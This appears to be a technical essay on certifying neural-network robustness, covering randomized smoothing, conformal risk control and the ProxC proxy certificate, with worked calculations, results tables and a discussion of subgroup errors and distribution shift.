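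The remaining assumption is that the word changes preserve the meaning. Casadio and colleagues mention that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a hidden state after each word. If two versions of a sentence share their first eight words, their hidden states after the eighth word are identical. A tool called ARC stores these states so it doesn't have to recompute them for every version. This reuse is exact and doesn't assume that the sentences are close, but it only works when they begin with the same words.

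Size is the main obstacle to using such proofs on language models. In Casadio and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the deterministic methods handle networks of up to about a million parameters. Randomized smoothing over word changes works on models of up to about a billion parameters, but its guarantees are probabilistic.

They suggest leaving the language model unverified and putting a small verified classifier in front of it. If a message's vector falls inside a proved box, the classifier is guaranteed to recognise it, and the system sends a fixed reply. This could work with a language model of any size, but it gives no guarantee for messages outside the boxes, and a new paraphrase may well fall outside them.

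## Statistical guarantees for inputs that were never verified

A sample of verified inputs can show how often a verifier would succeed on other inputs from the same source, even when a new photograph or paraphrase lies outside every verified region.

### From a sample to a rate

Suppose a verifier certifies 930 of 1,000 photographs drawn at random from a large collection. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sample's rate is likely to be from the collection's. For n independent draws, the chance that the two rates differ by t or more is at most

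2·exp(−2nt²).

For n = 1,000, this equals 5% at t = 0.043. With 95% confidence, the verifier would therefore certify between 88.7% and 97.3% of the collection. An exact binomial calculation also uses the observed rate, which narrows the range to about 91.2% to 94.5%. Halving the width of either range takes about four times as many photographs.

The rate depends on the verifier as well as the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines a network's robustness over a dataset as the share of inputs that a complete verifier certifies. An incomplete verifier's rate underestimates the network's robustness.

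*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) assesses a whole network by sampling inputs from a probabilistic program that models their source. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objects that input distributions like this make some inputs unlikely but don't rule them out.

The user can't tell from a rate which new photographs are safe, so a more useful guarantee needs a rule that approves some inputs and rejects others.

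### Limiting the errors of a quick check

A quick check will sometimes approve an input that isn't robust. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to set a check's strictness so that its average error rate stays below a chosen limit α. The method needs n calibration inputs for which the user knows the right answer. Let Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if the check wrongly approves calibration input i at strictness λ, and 0 otherwise. The user picks the lowest λ for which

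(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator covers the worst case, in which the check wrongly approves the new input. With 999 calibration inputs and a limit of 5%, the numerator can be at most 50, so the check may wrongly approve at most 49 of the calibration inputs.

To see why this works, suppose someone knew the answers for all 1,000 inputs, meaning the 999 calibration inputs and the new one. They could pick the lowest strictness at which the check wrongly approves at most 50 of the inputs. If each input is equally likely to be the new one, the chance that the check wrongly approves the new one is at most 5%. The user doesn't know the new input's answer, so they assume the check wrongly approves it. This leads to a strictness at least as high, which cannot increase the errors.

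That last step requires that raising λ never turns a rejection into an approval. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the error rate can come arbitrarily close to 100%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives guarantees for algorithms that don't meet it.

The limit applies to the error rate averaged over calibration sets as well as new inputs (see the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), so an unlucky calibration set can lead to an error rate above the limit.

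### How ProxC approves an input

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, apply conformal risk control to robustness. Their method, ProxC (short for "proxy certificate"), avoids most of the work of randomized smoothing. The user prepares it as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred inputs from the same source as the future ones. They need no human labels, but they must not come from the network's training data.
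2. Run randomized smoothing on each input to get its class and to find out whether smoothing certifies it at radius r.
3. Make one more noisy copy of each input and record the score, between 0 and 1, that the network gives to that class.
4. For a threshold λ, count a false approval whenever the score is above λ but smoothing did not certify the input.
5. Choose the lowest λ that keeps the count within the limit.

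ProxC classifies a new input by a vote over 50 noisy copies of it. It then makes one more noisy copy and approves the prediction if the chosen class scores above λ on that copy. This takes 51 runs of the network, compared with 2,000 for smoothing. If ProxC rejects an input, the system gives no guarantee for it in standalone use and runs full smoothing on it in fallback use.

The count in step 4 is conservative, because some inputs that smoothing fails to certify are robust. But ProxC's approval of an input proves nothing about the points around it, so the approval is not a certificate.

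### Allowing for altered inputs

The calibration inputs are unaltered, but an attacker may change a new input by a distance of up to r before it arrives. ProxC allows for this by calibrating to a lower limit,

αᵣ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function from the smoothing radius. For α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(α) is −1.645. Subtracting 0.28 gives −1.925, which corresponds to a limit of about 2.7%. With 999 calibration inputs, the check may then wrongly approve only 26 instead of 49.

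The correction applies the smoothing bound in reverse. If a noisy copy of the original input passes the check with probability p, an attacker who makes an alteration of size r can raise that probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), so 2.7% can become at most 5%. The same limit holds for the average when the probability varies between inputs. For example, if half the inputs have a probability of 0 and half have 5.4%, the attacker can raise the 5.4% to at most 9.3%, which brings the average to 4.6%.

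However, ProxC as published does not meet the bound's requirement that the check be the same before and after the alteration. It checks the score of whichever class wins the vote, and a successful attack changes the winner. Suppose the network labels 55% of an image's noisy copies "cat", with a score of 0.55, and the other 45% "dog", with a score of 0.95. The certified radius is 0.06, so smoothing does not certify the image at 0.14. If the threshold is 0.6, calibration checks only the cat score, which is too low to pass, and counts no false approval. An attacker who moves the image by 0.14 can raise the share of "dog" copies to 56%. "Dog" then wins the vote, and 56% of the noisy copies pass the check.

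If a fifth of all inputs were like this and smoothing certified the rest, the false-approval rate under attack would be about 11% with an exact vote, more than twice the limit. Checking the highest score of any class, a rule that Zargarbashi and colleagues also mention, would keep the rate within the limit because calibration would count the confident "dog" copies too. The problem may matter little in practice. When they attacked CIFAR-10 images, the average false-approval rate was at most 0.7% at every radius above zero for which calibration succeeded.

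### Results on images and text

The main experiment used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a radius of 0.14, noise of 0.5 and a limit of 5%.

| Method | Images approved | Approved without smoothing's support | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.06% | none | 2,000 |
| ProxC, standalone | 56.11% | 2.29% | 51 |
| ProxC, fallback | 72.35% | 2.29% | 829 |

The fallback accepts every image that either smoothing or ProxC accepts, so it approves more images than smoothing alone. Smoothing certifies 70.06%, and ProxC adds 2.29% that smoothing would have rejected. These extra approvals count as the permitted errors, although some of the images may be robust.

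The 2.29% is a share of all images, and it amounts to 4.1%, or about one in 25, of the standalone method's approvals. The average of 829 runs also needs correcting because it is based on ProxC rejecting 39.9% of images. An approval rate of 56.11% means that it rejected 43.89%, which would raise the average to about 907 runs. The fallback would still take less than half as many runs as smoothing.

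A radius of 0.14 doesn't cover even a one-step change in overall brightness. The table gives results for other radii and tasks, again with a limit of 5%.

| Task | Allowed change | Smoothing certifies | ProxC approves | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.25 | 79.0% | 58.6% | 1.8% |
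| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 61.2% | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| News topics, RoBERTa | 1 inserted token | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% |
| News topics, RoBERTa | 3 inserted tokens | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% |

ProxC approves far fewer images at larger radii because the corrected limit shrinks to 1.6% at 0.25 and 0.41% at 0.5. The fallback therefore saves less time. At 0.5, ProxC rejects 75% of ImageNet images, and the whole procedure is only 1.32 times as fast as smoothing. A version that does more computation during calibration, using 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input, raised the vision transformer's approvals at 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8% with no extra work for new inputs.

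Calibration sets also need a minimum size, because the extra 1 in the formula makes the limit impossible to meet unless n is at least 1/αᵣ − 1. That is 62 inputs at a radius of 0.25, 244 at 0.5 and about 1,200 at 0.75. Zargarbashi and colleagues mostly used 200 to 500, and ProxC approved nothing at 0.75. They attribute the failure on attacked CIFAR-10 images to the difficulty of the problem, but the size of the calibration set is enough to explain it.

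The false-approval rate depends partly on which images happen to be drawn for calibration. Across 500 random calibration sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images each, the rate on unaltered images at a radius of 0.25 averaged 1.58%, just under the corrected limit of 1.60%. The standard deviation was 0.61 percentage points, so many individual sets must have exceeded the limit.

In the news experiment, the noise is random token deletion. A paraphrase that replaces most of a sentence is far outside an allowance of three inserted tokens, but ProxC can still approve it as a new input. The calibration sentences don't have to resemble the paraphrase, only come from the same source. This kind of transfer is therefore very different from checking that a new input lies inside a stored region.

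### When a rare group has all the errors

A pointwise guarantee covers each approved input separately, while a marginal guarantee limits only the average error rate. Suppose 2% of the photographs sent to a system show night scenes, and the network is not robust on any of them. If ProxC approves all the night scenes and makes no mistakes on the daytime ones, its false-approval rate is 2%. That is within a 5% limit, even though every approval of a night scene is wrong and a sound verifier would have rejected them all.

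Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. They calculate that if a group makes up a share δ of the population, an overall error rate of at most αδ keeps the group's error rate at or below α, because a higher rate within the group would push the overall rate above αδ. Keeping the error rate at or below 5% in a group that makes up 2% of the population therefore requires an overall rate of 0.1%, at which ProxC would approve far fewer inputs.

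For prediction intervals, Barber and colleagues prove that no method does much better than this if it must protect every group of that size and makes no assumptions about the data. Under those conditions, a guarantee for each individual requires infinitely wide intervals, a limit that *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) restates. Pointwise robustness certificates are still possible, because a verifier can examine the network around each new input instead of inferring the answer from other inputs.

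A user who knows the groups in advance can calibrate a separate threshold for each, but every group then needs enough calibration inputs. This would help with night scenes only if the user had made them a separate group.

ProxC's errors are spread unevenly across classes and scores. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, false approvals made up 3.5% of all truck images and 2.1% of all dog images, against a corrected limit of 3.0%. The differences were larger as a share of approved images. About 12% of the approvals for cats and deer were false, compared with 4% for ships. The errors were also concentrated just above the threshold. The false-approval rate was 10% to 11% among images that scored between 0.66 and 0.88, compared with 0.1% in the top tenth of scores. A user who needs greater reliability could therefore raise the threshold and accept fewer approvals.

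### When new inputs come from a different source

The bag argument assumes that the new input is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. This follows from exchangeability, which *MultiRisk* (2025) describes informally as every ordering of the data points being equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but a thousand frames from a summer drive and one from a winter drive are not, because the winter frame is recognisably different from the rest.

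If the source of the inputs changes, the guaranteed limit no longer applies. Suppose a check wrongly approves 1% of daytime photographs and 40% of night photographs. When 2% of photographs are taken at night, the overall rate of wrong approvals is 1.8%. If winter raises that share to 50%, the rate becomes 20.5%, although neither the network nor the check has changed.

A small change in the source of inputs can raise the error rate only slightly. If the calibration inputs are independent draws from the old source, and no event's probability differs by more than 1 percentage point between the old and new sources, the error rate can rise by at most 1 point. But users rarely know how large the change is. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general bound that adds up the differences for every calibration input. With 999 inputs, a difference of 0.1 points for each adds up to almost 100 points,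 which makes that bound useless here.

They also show how to restore the limit by giving more weight to calibration inputs that are more common in the new source, which requires knowing or estimating how much more common they are. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) develops another variant for data that aren't exchangeable. For ProxC, Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on a few recent inputs. This is relatively easy because smoothing provides the answers, so nobody has to label the inputs. The user still has to notice the change, though.

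An attacker can also cause the change deliberately. ProxC's correction covers alterations of size r to inputs from the usual source, but it does not cover an attacker who chooses the inputs. For example, someone who knew that the system wrongly approved night scenes could send only night scenes.

### Distance to verified examples as the check

In principle, the check could compare activations inside the network. A user would store the activation vectors of several thousand verified inputs at one layer, then approve a new input if its vector at that layer lay within a distance t of the nearest stored one. Approval would not prove that the new input was robust, but conformal risk control could limit how often the rule was wrong.

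The statistical conditions are easy to meet. Reducing t can only remove approvals, as the method requires. The stored examples must be separate from the calibration inputs, because an input in both groups would be at distance zero from its stored copy. To allow for altered inputs as ProxC does, the rule would have to use the activation vector of a noisy copy. If these conditions were met, the error limit would hold even if distance were unrelated to robustness.

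In that case, though, the rule would approve very little. On ImageNet, smoothing failed to certify about 30% of images at a radius of 0.14. A rule that approved images at random could approve only 9% of them before its false approvals reached the corrected limit of 2.7%. ProxC approved 56%. A distance rule works well only if robust inputs are closer to the stored examples than non-robust ones.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that the margin can perfectly separate robust from non-robust inputs at every radius, with a threshold for each radius, if and only if it ranks inputs in the same order as their distance from the nearest input of a different class. The same reasoning applies to any score, including activation distance. For a check at a single radius, the score only has to separate inputs whose distance is below that radius from those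 whose distance is above it.

Ngnawé and colleagues ranked inputs by margin and by distance to the decision boundary, which they estimated with an attack that can overestimate it. The two rankings agreed well for most of the robustly trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks they tested, with a correlation of up to 0.86. Two networks had weaker correlations, and the margin was much worse at detecting their non-robust inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues also note that a small Lipschitz constant limits how fast the margin can change, but a less robust input can still have a larger margin.

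Distance to verified examples might rank inputs badly because it ignores whether an input lies toward the class boundary or away from it. Suppose the class changes at 0 along a line of activation values, and an input is robust only if its value is at least 0.5. The stored verified example is at 0.6. A new input at 0.45 is only 0.15 away but is not robust, while one at 3 is 2.4 away and very robust. Storing another verified example near 3 would let the rule approve the second input, but it wouldn't make the rule reject the first. It might help to also store inputs that failed verification, and to compare a new input's distance to the nearest verified example with its distance to the nearest failed one.

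*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) describes a similar rule that compares a new input's activation vector with those of training examples and applies a distance threshold. It first removes training examples that lie too close to an example with a different label. The remaining examples have labels but no certificates. Activation monitors also compare new inputs with unverified stored patterns.

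No one appears to have published a test of distance to verified examples as an acceptance rule. A fair test would set the same error limit for this rule, the margin and ProxC's score, then compare how many new inputs each accepts. The margin is a demanding baseline because computing it takes only one run of the network and no search through stored examples.
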